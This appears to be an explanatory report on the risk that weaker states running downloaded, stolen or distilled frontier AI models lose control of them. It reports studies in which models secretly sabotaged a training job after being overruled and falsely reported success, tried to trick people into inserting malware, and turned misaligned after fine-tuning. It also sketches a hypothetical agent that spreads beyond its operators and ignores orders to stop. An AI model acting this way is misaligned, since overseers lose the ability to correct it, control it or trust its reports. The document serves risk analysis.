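# Loss of control when less capable states run frontier AI models

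## The risk stated, and the terms it needs

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Only a few organisations, nearly all in the United States and China, can build one. Running one is much easier, because a finished model is a set of computer files that any government can run if it obtains them and has enough suitable chips. Most research on AI risk is about what might go wrong at the organisations that build these models. A smaller body of work covers whether some governments that only run them will do so with little testing or supervision, and whether a model run this way could act in ways that nobody intended and nobody could then stop.

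Suppose a state that could never have trained a frontier model downloads one. Its cyber command, the part of the military that breaks into foreign networks and defends its own, installs the model on a few racks of servers, modifies it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and gives it a standing order to get into a rival's government networks and stay there. Two officers check on it occasionally. Some weeks later, it is running on machines they never assigned to it, in countries where they have no access, and ordering it to stop has no effect. Nobody wanted this outcome. This case is invented, and every step of it is disputable.

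### What the state has downloaded

The files contain the model's weights, the long list of numbers it learned in training. The developer is the organisation that trained it. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and change it, so many developers keep theirs on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that this lets the developer keep applying safeguards for as long as the service runs. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this continuing control and cannot get it back.

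Running a model is called inference, and the computing power available for it (inference compute) limits how many copies can work at once and how fast. Running one copy takes far less computing power than training the model did. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. The cyber command might fine-tune its copy on the rival's administrative jargon, or to remove the refusals. The command would then connect the model to software tools, making it an agent that can carry out long tasks by itself. It would also set the agent's permissions, which define what the agent may read, change, spend or command without asking a person.

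The cyber command is the operator, meaning the organisation that runs a copy of the model. When a leading company uses its own model in-house, it is both developer and operator. Here the two are unconnected organisations. The developer, which knows how the model behaved in testing, cannot see what this copy is doing. The operator can, but it may know very little about the model.

### What counts as losing control

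Experts from more than thirty countries and international bodies advised on the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly.

The word "anyone" makes this test demanding. If a rival's hackers hijacked the cyber command's agent, the command would lose control of it, but the hackers would gain it, so the case would not meet the test. An agent that internet companies in three countries could shut down in an afternoon would not meet it either.

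Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires an AI system with capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. The first two come largely with the model's weights, though fine-tuning can shift them. The operator sets the third, so a careless state could differ most from a careful one there. The environment depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. A cyber command would score high on all of these, since it has little use for an agent that can't reach foreign networks.

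This is active loss of control, in which the system's own behaviour defeats oversight. In passive loss of control, people rely on AI decisions until they can no longer check or reverse them. That might well happen in a short-staffed ministry, but it is a slower problem with different remedies. The argument about weak states mostly concerns the active kind.

Experts disagree about whether any of this can happen. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI systems at the time showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low for loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues rated the quality of 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication (an AI system obtaining computers and running copies of itself without human help). They judged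 loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious weaknesses. This rating is not an estimate of probability. The studies tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating could be too high or too low for newer models.

Definitions also differ on whose control counts. Uuk and colleagues say control fails when the developer can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. This works well enough for models on a company's own servers but rather badly for open-weight models. A developer can no longer steer a model once it publishes the weights, so every downloaded copy would count as a loss of control, even one that does exactly what its operator asks.

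Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reviewed the existing definitions and found no common one. A bill by the US senators Hawley and Blumenthal, for example, would count a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. So they sorted the scenarios by degree. They took 12 concrete ones from the literature and placed each by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), with economic damage standing in for both. Three degrees came out of this:

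- Deviation is an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. The damage stays below the level at which US agencies treat an event as a national one.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and containing it is difficult but possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is as severe as an event can be, and permanent, as with the extinction of humanity.

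They warn that the boundaries are not exact. In the cyber command's case, a deviation might be an agent that locks the ministry out of its own mail servers for a day, which would not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition. Bounded loss of control might be an agent that copies itself through hospital and port systems in a dozen countries until engineers clear it out over several months. That is still very far from extinction, and evidence that it could happen is only weak evidence that extinction could. The scheme also has no name for harm that is modest but permanent, such as scattered copies of an agent that are never fully cleared from the internet. A model somewhat behind the frontier might cause that kind of harm.

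### Misalignment, misuse and plain error

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, had tried during testing to trick people into inserting malware into an open-source software project. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes the hacks as unintended and unwanted. Because nobody ordered them, they count as misalignment, meaning that the system pursued something the party in charge did not intend. If an intelligence service had ordered them, they would have been misuse, in which the operator wants the harm and the model helps cause it.

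Misaligned behaviour needn't look sinister. Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) includes the example of an agent that is supposed to save its user money on a phone plan and simply cancels it.

An agent can pursue the aim its operator gave it and still make a harmful mistake, such as getting one digit of an address wrong and wiping the wrong server. Stix and colleagues call this a "pure malfunction" and argue that, in a system with enough access, it too could set off a loss of control, even if researchers had solved the alignment problem. That seems right, though an agent that has simply made an error isn't hiding it or resisting correction, so the operator should usually have an easier time stopping it.

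Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. An operator might release a self-spreading agent on purpose, which would be misuse, and then be unable to call it back, which would be loss of control. Bengio and colleagues allow for this overlap by recognizing that somebody might design or instruct a system to undermine human control.

Misalignment is also relative to somebody. Uuk and colleagues call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues what its developer intends. A downloaded model that refused to help the cyber command black out a city would then be aligned with its developer and misaligned with its operator, and most outsiders would welcome the refusal. The worrying model follows neither. Even that model may stay under control, because, as Uuk and colleagues note, sufficient safety measures can contain a system whose aims are wrong, but this depends heavily on the operator.

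### Which states are less capable

A less capable state can obtain and run a frontier model but could not have built it, and it lacks much of the skill or many of the institutions needed to run it safely. It may be short of compute (advanced chips and the power to run them) or of engineers who can install, adapt and monitor a large model. It may have almost nobody with the safety expertise to test a model for aims its developer never intended. It may also lack independent oversight, with no auditor, court, legislature or press that could tell the security services to switch a model off.

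These shortages do not all increase the risk. A shortage of chips and engineers limits the scale of any misjudgment about a model, because the state can run only a few copies and connect them to only a few things. A shortage of expertise and oversight only increases the risk. The most dangerous case is therefore probably a state with money for hardware and nobody to question its use, rather than the poorest or most isolated state.

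Pilz and colleagues divide actors by how much they spend on training compute. Large investors push the frontier forward, secondary actors spend heavily without aiming at the frontier, and individuals, academics and small projects work on tight budgets. This division helps with the first half of the definition because it shows who could have built the model. It doesn't cover the second half, since a government can buy a very large data centre and have no one qualified to check what runs inside it.

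North Korea fits the definition best. It has experienced state hackers, sanctions keep most advanced chips out, and no institution outside the leadership can question what the security services do. But it is unclear whether North Korea could run enough copies of a frontier model to matter.

Iran is a less clear example of a less capable state, because its universities train good engineers, some of whom could surely fine-tune and monitor a model competently. But it is short of chips, and its security services answer to almost no one but the leadership.

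A rich middle power with a national AI programme, such as the United Arab Emirates, is hard to classify. It can buy chips and hire people from abroad. More than half of its working-age population uses AI tools, as in Singapore, according to estimates that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, but wide use is weak evidence of supervision. The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Singapore appear on the published list of places that nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, while Iran and North Korea do not. The United States is also missing, so the list is weak evidence too. Whether such a state counts as less capable depends mostly on whether anybody independent can inspect the AI systems its army and intelligence services run, which will differ between countries.

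A faction in a civil war is not a state, so it falls outside the definition. But a faction that holds territory, collects taxes and commands an army could use a model much as a government would, with fewer people to watch it, so it makes sense to treat such factions as an extreme version of the same problem. Many factions could fit this description. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the series began in 1946.

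China is a different case, regardless of how open its government is, because it has developers at or near the frontier, many engineers, and its own safety researchers. A Chinese agency might still run a model recklessly, as an American one might, but either could consult people in its own country who have built such systems and know how they fail. The danger from China's AI programme belongs in the same category as the danger at the leading developers, which is the baseline for judging the danger from weaker states.

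### The argument in six premises

The worry about the cyber command, put as an argument, comes to this:

1. Weaker states will obtain frontier models, or models close enough behind the frontier to matter.
2. The copy that such a state runs may pursue aims that neither its developer nor its operator intended.
3. Some of these states will run it with weak safety practices, meaning little testing before use, broad permissions, thin monitoring and no rehearsed way to stop it.
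4. A failure can grow past the operator's power to stop it.
5. Outsiders, whether other governments, internet companies or the original developer, cannot reliably stop it in time.
6. All this adds materially to the danger that already exists at the leading developers.

The first five form a chain. The fourth and fifth are separate because the definition includes the word "anyone", so an operator's failure becomes a loss of control only if everyone else fails too. The sixth is a comparison, and one could reject it while accepting the other five. Leading developers reach each new capability first and run it at the largest scale. If their models share the same faults, the worst may happen with those developers before a weaker state has a copy. If the developers use their lead time (the gap between a capability's first appearance with them and its arrival among weaker actors) to find the faults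 and build defences, the world may be able to cope with the careless operators who come later.

Part of the argument's appeal is simple arithmetic. If thirty operators each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance of at least one failure that year is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. These inputs are made up, and independence is the weakest assumption, because several operators may well be running the same weights with the same hidden defect. Their failures would then tend to happen together, so a year with no failures would be more likely than the calculation implies, but a year with any failures would tend to have more of them.

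The premises were developed piecemeal, and Pilz and colleagues supplied much of the first in 2023. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They reasoned that such falls in cost let more actors reach any given level of performance and let the biggest spenders reach new levels, so dangerous capabilities tend to appear first with the biggest spenders and then spread. In a short passage on misaligned models, they add that even if a leading developer correctly judged a model uncontrollable and never deployed it, the ability to build another would still spread until somebody deployed one. They had in mind actors who train their own models, but a state that downloads or steals a model doesn't have to wait until it can afford to train one.

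In early 2025, people who work on AI safety were discussing an objection to the prevailing research agenda. The objection was that techniques for controlling AI systems assume the operator wants to use them, which may not be true of everyone who downloads an open-weight model.

In May of that year the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). The institute is a Californian non-profit that regards human extinction as a likely result of present AI development. Barnett and Scher name the spread of powerful AI to rogue states and terrorists among the factors that worsen catastrophic risk. Their term "misuse" includes disasters that incautious actors cause by accident, so it might cover the cyber command's failure. They connect proliferation to loss of control in a different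 way, arguing that a pause becomes harder to agree on as more actors become able to do frontier AI research. They also expect loss of control by default from any superintelligence that developers build soon. On that view the sixth premise matters less, because the leading developers are already dangerous enough. But they list as an open question how the world would shut down a capable AI system that had escaped, which is the fifth premise in the form of a question.

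Kempkey and colleagues (August 2026) come closest to making the whole argument. They test the assumption that wars between great powers matter far more for catastrophic AI risk than all other wars do. One of their three hypotheses is that smaller wars increase the expected harm from loss of control, because AI systems are deployed hastily, weak institutions give them wider powers, and failures are hard to notice and contain. They define loss of control more broadly than Bengio and colleagues do, as any case where the operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override the system. They call this hypothesis their most speculative, do not quantify it, and treat it as a priority for further work rather than a finding. It also depends on the actors in smaller wars getting hold of highly capable models, and they do not try to forecast when that might happen.

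## How weaker states obtain frontier models

A state that cannot train a frontier model can still download open weights, steal closed ones, train its own model on another model's outputs (distillation), or pay for access. The first premise holds if any one of these routes works, but they differ in what the state gets along with the model. It usually doesn't get most of what the developer has besides the weights: the training code and data, tools for monitoring the model in use, and employees who remember what went wrong in testing.

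| Route | Weights | Training code | Monitoring tools | People who know the model | Can the developer cut the state off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Yes | Rarely | Sometimes a content filter | No, only public guides | No |
| Theft | Yes | Only if the thief takes it too | Only if the thief takes them too | No | No |
| Distillation | Those of a weaker imitation | The state's own | The state's own, if any | The state's own staff, for the imitation | Only from further outputs |
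| Paid access over the internet | No | No | The developer keeps and uses them | The developer's staff, at a distance | Yes |
| Licensed copy on the state's own premises | Usually, perhaps encrypted | No | Often | Support staff, while the contract lasts | From support and updates, perhaps not from the copy |

### Open weights, and how far behind they are

Downloading a frontier model is the easiest way to obtain it. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) fits on an ordinary portable drive if each parameter is stored in one byte. If a country has poor internet connections, its government could have an embassy download the files and send the drive home.

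Licences do little to stop weaker states from using models whose weights are public. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbade military use, yet Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on one of them. A government already under sanctions has even less to fear from breaching a licence.

A state that downloads a model's weights typically also gets a description of the model's design, some test results and free software for running it. It can fine-tune the model, but would struggle to find out where an odd behaviour came from because developers rarely publish the training data or the full training code. Some developers also publish a filter, such as Meta's Llama Guard (December 2023), which flags text on forbidden subjects like weapons. This helps against a user who wants a bomb recipe, but is not much use against an AI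 agent that does the wrong thing while writing inoffensive text.

Open models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in November 2024 that open models had matched the benchmark scores of closed ones after 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The methods differ, so the two figures don't show how much the gap shrank, and neither covers models released in 2026.

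The practical lag for a weaker state is probably longer than such figures suggest. Developers use a new model in-house before they release it, and a lag measured from the release date leaves out that period. Some open models may also do better on benchmarks than on long, messy tasks. The state's engineers also need time to turn the model's files into a working agent.

How much this delay matters depends on what level of capability is dangerous. If a closed model can first run a long network intrusion without help in January, an open model can do it in April with a three-month lag, or in November of the following year with a 22-month lag. Either way, the weaker state gains the capability, even though closed models have advanced further by then. Someone who rejects the first premise because of the lag therefore has to argue that a model stops being dangerous as it falls behind, which would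 require defences to improve in the meantime.

This route depends on at least one developer near the frontier continuing to publish its models. If all such developers stopped, the models already in circulation would slowly become outdated.

### What North Korea and Iran have done so far

In August 2026 Genians, a South Korean cybersecurity firm, published evidence that North Korean hackers run language models on their own machines. The hackers belong to Kimsuky, a group under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence agency. Genians had spent months tracking the servers that Kimsuky used to control infected computers, and found from the logs that the group also used them for development work.

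Kimsuky had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running models locally. In the Ollama folder, Genians found key files that the program creates when it is first started, so the group had at least launched it. The GPT4All folder contained a database of the kind the program builds when a user connects it to documents to ask questions about them. Genians notes that such a setup could find the valuable items in a large set of stolen files. A local model also suits spies because nothing they type reaches an outside company.

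Kimsuky, an experienced hacking group, had collected software components for building agents into its own programs and tools for transcribing recorded speech. It had also saved public Korean-language blog tutorials on subjects such as calling a language model from C#, a common programming language. Genians found no large training data sets or fine-tuned models, and judged that Kimsuky was still learning how to fit existing models into its attacks.

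Genians does not name the models that Kimsuky ran. All three programs work on a PC, so the models may well have been small and far below the frontier. The group also still used closed models. One member typed a question in Korean about disabling a reporting feature in Microsoft Defender, translated it with Google Translate and pasted the English into ChatGPT. *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyber attacks, report says*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, notes that the findings have not been independently verified.

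North Korea also has an official chatbot, Fountain of Wisdom, which it showed at an IT exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026. 38 North, an American research group that monitors the country, described the chatbot from a state television report. According to New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom*, which summarises that description, a university institute built it with a company that sells smartphones, most likely on an open-weight model such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. Tom's Hardware's *North Korea shows off new 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* leaves open whether the makers trained a model, fine-tuned one, attached a search system to one, or only wrote instructions for one.

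As a safeguard, the chatbot uses a classifier to sort incoming questions and displays a notice forbidding those with "socio-political content". So North Korean engineers can restrict a model's behavior when their superiors care about it, and in this case their superiors seem to have cared about political talk.

Some of the evidence on Iran concerns a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See*, written by Hamdi Malik for the Washington Institute in November 2026, draws on a report Anthropic published in September. Anthropic found that Iranian users had used Claude for domestic surveillance, malware and research on how to target US naval forces. It also found that a weapons team in Houthi-held territory had used Claude to develop guidance software. The team's rocket test apparently failed, and Anthropic saw no evidence of a working weapon. But the team used AI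 to investigate the failure and built simulation tools that would keep working offline if it lost access to Claude.

Because the work passed through Anthropic's servers, the company could see it and end these users' access. Nobody can see how an open-weight model is used on an Iranian server in the same way. Malik writes that growing evidence shows Iran and its proxies using AI, especially open-weight models, for warfare, repression and propaganda. But the cases he takes from Anthropic's report all involve Claude, so they are only indirect evidence of how Iran uses open-weight models.

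These cases show access and misuse, not loss of control. As far as anyone has reported, the models did roughly what their users asked, and none escaped from its operator. But the cases are weak evidence of safety, because the closed models ran under a company's supervision, the local ones were probably weak, and neither government would likely announce an accident.

### Theft

A successful theft would remove the lag. The usual scale for judging how well a developer guards its weights comes from RAND, an American research organisation with long experience of defence work. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues define five security levels by the kind of attacker that each would probably stop:

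- Level 1 stops an amateur, roughly one competent person with a few days and up to $1,000.
- Level 2 stops a professional looking for easy targets, with a few weeks and up to $10,000.
- Level 3 stops a criminal syndicate or a malicious insider. The benchmark is about ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million.
- Level 4 stops the ordinary operations of the leading state hacking organisations, with about a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million.
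- Level 5 stops the highest-priority operations of the few most capable states, with about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

In early December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary by Protothema, a Greek news outlet, two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were at or slightly below level three on RAND's security scale. By RAND's definitions, security at around that level would probably stop a criminal gang from stealing a model, or come close to doing so, but a leading intelligence service would have a good chance of succeeding if it kept trying for a year. The sources are unnamed, so the rating deserves some caution, but neither company disputed it in the replies that Protothema gives. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment, and OpenAI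 said that it used several layers of protection.

Not every weaker state has hackers of that standard. North Korea may, given that the FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. It also has a way to place insiders. According to Tom's Hardware, its fake IT workers use stolen identities to take remote jobs abroad. A worker with legitimate access to a developer's systems is already past many of the defences that an outsider would have to break.

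A state without hackers who can steal a frontier model might get a copy from an ally that has stolen one. Copying the files takes almost no money or effort, although a sensible ally would worry about who might get them next.

The size of the files helps the defender a little. A 1.05-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, the transfer takes 97 days, which leaves more time to notice it.

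Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, and the best-known cases are leaks by people who had legitimate access. Somebody posted Meta's first Llama model online in 2023, after Meta had shared it with researchers, and a customer's employee leaked a model from the French developer Mistral in 2024. A state that stole weights would have good reason to hide it, so the small number of known cases is only weak evidence that no state has done so.

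A state that stole a closed model would get a newer model than it could obtain by other means, but would know less about it. An open release comes with instructions and compatible software, whereas a closed model may depend on software that the developer wrote for its own servers, which the state would also have to steal or rebuild. The stolen files might contain an unfinished version that the developer had not yet tested or trained to refuse any requests. If the model then behaved strangely, the state probably could not ask the developer for help.

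### Distillation

To distil a model, a state or company sends many questions to a strong model, saves the answers, and fine-tunes a weaker model to reproduce them. Researchers at Stanford used this method in 2023 to make a model called Alpaca for less than $600. They spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and less than $100 on fine-tuning Meta's smallest Llama model with them.

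A weaker model trained on a stronger model's outputs can seem more capable than it is. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that such models picked up the original's confident style, but closed little or none of the gap with it on tasks that the copied examples did not cover well. More recent evidence is less reassuring, because training on a model's reasoning seems to transfer much more skill than training on its answers alone. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1 with the reasoning included. One with 32 billion parameters then solved about 73 per cent of the problems from a hard mathematics competition for American school students.

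A state that distills a frontier model, by training its own model on the frontier model's outputs, ends up with its own weights, its own training code and staff with some experience of training models. It doesn't get the original's weights, and it needs a decent model to start from. It also needs a steady supply of outputs, which the original's developer can cut off if it notices. The Houthi team did something similar but cruder when it used a rented model to build offline tools that would still work after the rental ended.

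A state with few engineers is unlikely to distil a frontier model well. Distillation probably matters to it indirectly, when a competent developer elsewhere distils a closed model and publishes the result, so that anyone can download a similar model sooner. Whether the distilled model inherits a flaw from the original depends on how models acquire their aims, which is the subject of the second premise.

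### Purchase and licence

Most governments will buy frontier models. If a ministry pays for access over the internet, the developer can still monitor the model and shut off the service, so a failure is easier to notice and stop. This is the safest way for a weak state to use a frontier model when the concern is loss of control. Intelligence services will like it least, because a foreign company can read what their officers type.

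Some vendors install models on the customer's premises. Mistral sells versions that customers run on their own machines, and Google announced in 2025 that it would supply its Gemini models on servers that customers could cut off from the internet. Such a contract can include documentation, monitoring software and support from engineers who know the product, which a state that steals or downloads a model doesn't get. But the logs stay with the customer, and the vendor's staff may never learn what a secret agency does with the model. If a coup or new sanctions end the contract, the engineers leave, and whether the model still runs depends on how the vendor locked it.

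North Korea and Iran can't openly buy from American companies, so this route matters most for rich states with weak oversight. The Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, warns that Saudi Arabia's growing partnerships with technology firms could lay the groundwork for more pervasive state monitoring. That warning is about misuse, but the same contracts would also put capable models into security services that no independent body inspects.

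### How much computing power a state needs

A state that holds the weights still needs machines to run them. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters take up 1,050 gigabytes (GB). A common type of AI server contains eight accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. If these are Nvidia H200s, with 141 GB of memory each, the server has 1,128 GB in total and can hold one copy of the weights with only 78 GB to spare.

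One copy can serve many agents at once, because they share the weights. What each agent needs for itself is working memory for the text it has read and written so far. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek has reported that its V3 model, whose design saves memory, needs about 70 kilobytes per token. An agent in the middle of a long task might hold 100,000 tokens, and so about 7 GB. With that figure, the memory allows roughly this many agents:

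| Servers | Bytes per parameter | Memory left after loading the weights | Agents holding 100,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 TB | 11 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 TB | 85 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 TB | 170 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.33 TB | 330 |

The model's weights nearly fill the first server's memory, so adding a second server makes room for far more agents than the first could hold. Storing each parameter in half a byte also makes room for many more agents, but reduces quality somewhat. The actual number of agents would be somewhat lower because the software needs memory too.

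Speed is less of a constraint than memory. DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that each of its eight-chip servers produced about 14,800 tokens per second on average while running a 671-billion-parameter model. That would be enough for 740 agents at 20 tokens per second each. But DeepSeek's users had much shorter contexts than these agents would, around 5,000 tokens on average, and its servers were part of a large, carefully tuned system that a small agency could hardly match.

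The speed at which chips read memory gives a rough limit on how fast agents can work on long tasks. To produce one new token for every agent, the chips must read nearly all the model's weights and every agent's working memory. For 300 agents, that is 1.05 TB of weights plus 2.1 TB of working memory, or 3.15 TB. Three servers contain 24 H200 chips, each of which can read 4.8 TB per second, for a total of 115 TB per second. One step therefore takes about 27 milliseconds, which limits each agent to 37 tokens per second. If an inefficient installation achieves a third of that, each agent still writes about 12 tokens per second, which is faster than most people can read.

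Agents must also read documents and tool output, which takes more computing time. Doubling the hardware to allow for this gives six servers, or 48 chips, for 300 agents. The servers would draw about 60 kilowatts, as much as two dozen electric kettles. At 2025 prices of perhaps $300,000 to $400,000 each, they would cost around $2 million, and more on the black market.

This estimate could easily be several times too low. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model uses about seven times as much working memory per token as DeepSeek's, and with a similar design the same 300 agents would fill 15 servers, not counting overheads. Developers of closed models do not publish the models' sizes, and a stolen one might have far more than a trillion parameters. A fair estimate seems to be between three servers and a few dozen.

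For the smallest operations, a state may not need restricted chips. In January 2025 Matthew Carrigan, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, described a computer costing about $6,000, with no accelerator, that ran DeepSeek's R1 at six to eight tokens per second. At seven tokens per second, one agent could generate about 600,000 tokens a day, which might be enough for a slow intrusion into a single network.

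### Whether scarce chips keep weaker states harmless

The case for expecting little from states with few advanced chips rests on the nonproliferation chapter of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that threats of retaliation can restrain a great power, but that terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they call "rogue actors", are less predictable, so other states should limit what rogue actors can do. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium and to know where each one is.

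Proponents of chip controls argue that compute largely determines how capable an AI system is, that few companies can make the chips, and that officials can count chips and stop them at a border, which is much harder to do with ideas and data. If all this holds, a state that can't get chips can't get dangerous AI. As evidence, they report a correlation of 96.5 per cent between the compute behind a model and its combined benchmark performance, and they say the underlying relationship has held across fifteen orders of magnitude.

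However, that correlation is between performance and the compute that developers used for training. It is good evidence that a pariah state won't build a frontier model, but less capable states by definition don't build them. When a state downloads or steals a model, somebody else has already paid for the training. The comparison with uranium fails for the same reason. To build a bomb, a state must make or buy a minimum amount of fissile material, whereas it needs only about one server to run a trillion-parameter model.

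Besides making chips scarce, Hendrycks and colleagues want safeguards within AI systems and better protection for weights. They call for several lines of defence because no single one is likely to hold. Their chapter is best read as a case for chip scarcity as one of these measures. Their evidence doesn't establish the stronger claim that scarcity makes weaker states harmless.

A shortage of chips limits how many AI systems a state can run at once. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a country's power will depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it can run them on. With six servers, a cyber command could work on a fair number of targets at once, but it could not run a large AI research programme or automate much of its administration. 38 North, as quoted by New Atlas, makes a similar point about North Korea, where the lack of large data centres "could hamper deployment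 of the most advanced models".

Several things weaken this limit. Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellite images to reveal undeclared data centres easily, which is plausible for a site that needs its own power station but not for six servers in a basement. A state can also rent computing capacity. According to hi-tech.ua's *North Korea is likely using artificial intelligence and cloud services*, which summarises another 38 North report, sanctions have held back North Korea's own AI infrastructure, but it could lease capacity from cloud providers. This is weak evidence, and a provider that discovered who the customer was could switch the machines off. More important in the long run, if the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps falling, as Pilz and colleagues argue, a fixed stock of smuggled chips will achieve higher performance every year.

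The operator's chips limit how many agents it can start, but they would not limit an agent that had escaped its control and learned to get computing power elsewhere, on rented or hijacked machines. Whether any model can do that reliably is part of the fourth premise. If none can, the shortage of chips limits the danger from a state like North Korea to what a few hundred agents could do before somebody stopped them. The limit for a militia with one server is much lower.

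Chip scarcity offers the least protection against a rich state with an unsupervised security service, because such a state mainly needs money and export licences to get chips.

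## Why a copy may not do what its operator intends

A shortage of chips limits how many agents a state can run, but has no effect on whether they do what the state wants. According to the second premise, a copy may pursue aims that neither its developer nor its operator intended. This could come about in four ways:

- The developer's training leaves a fault in the weights, and every copy shares it.
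- The operator's own fine-tuning creates a fault.
- Somebody plants a hidden behaviour in the weights before the operator gets them. This could be the developer, a thief, or an intermediary who passes the files on.
- The developer's service relied on monitors and filters to catch bad behaviour, and these stay behind when the weights leave.

### Faults that every copy inherits

Developers train a model on a great deal of text and then reward the outputs that people or other models rate highly, rather than programming its aims directly. The resulting behaviour is close to, but not exactly, what the developer wanted. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), says that the leading companies have yet to find a clear method for training models that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

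*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers for such faults, including two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. In one simulation, the model is a research agent at an AI company. Its team is about to run a training job that would remove a model's capacity for introspection. The agent learns from the team's messages that it has already objected and that the project lead has overruled it.

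Twelve models each went through this scenario 20 times. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the job in 19 runs and concealed it in 11. In one of those 11, it swapped in a file of zeros so that the training would change nothing, reported that the job had succeeded, and disclosed the swap only when the project lead asked direct questions. DeepSeek V4 interfered in 8 runs and told the team each time. Kimi K2.6 interfered openly in 10 runs and secretly in one.

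The simulations show that several models, including two that anyone can download, will sometimes override the person in charge without being told to, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario for particular models, so they warn against ranking models by the results. In addition, 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs included a remark that the situation might be a test.

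The models seem to have interfered on something like moral grounds. A cyber command would give its agents far more to object to than a research team would, so a model whose developer trained it to have scruples might defy a security service more often than it defies a company. The agent might then work against the officers without telling them, and they would struggle to predict what it did next. This is a guess from simulations of office work, and models might behave differently in a military setting.

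Developers can reduce inherited faults. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models from nine developers in scenarios meant to elicit blackmail, espionage and murder, and found that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have largely fixed the problem in their latest models. But one of those models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, still interfered in 13 of 20 runs of the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, though always openly. So a fix for known scenarios may not work in new ones. Neither company releases the weights of its best models, so a state that downloads its model will usually get one from another developer.

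A distilled model may also inherit faults from the original. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model favour owls, had it generate only lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Misalignment passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations. The effect appeared only when both models came from the same base model. A state that distils an American closed model into a Chinese open one would therefore probably avoid this hidden transfer, but its model could still learn any bad behaviour visible in the original's answers.

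### What fine-tuning can add

Fine-tuning can change much more than the operator intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice.

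How often this happened depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how broad the change was.

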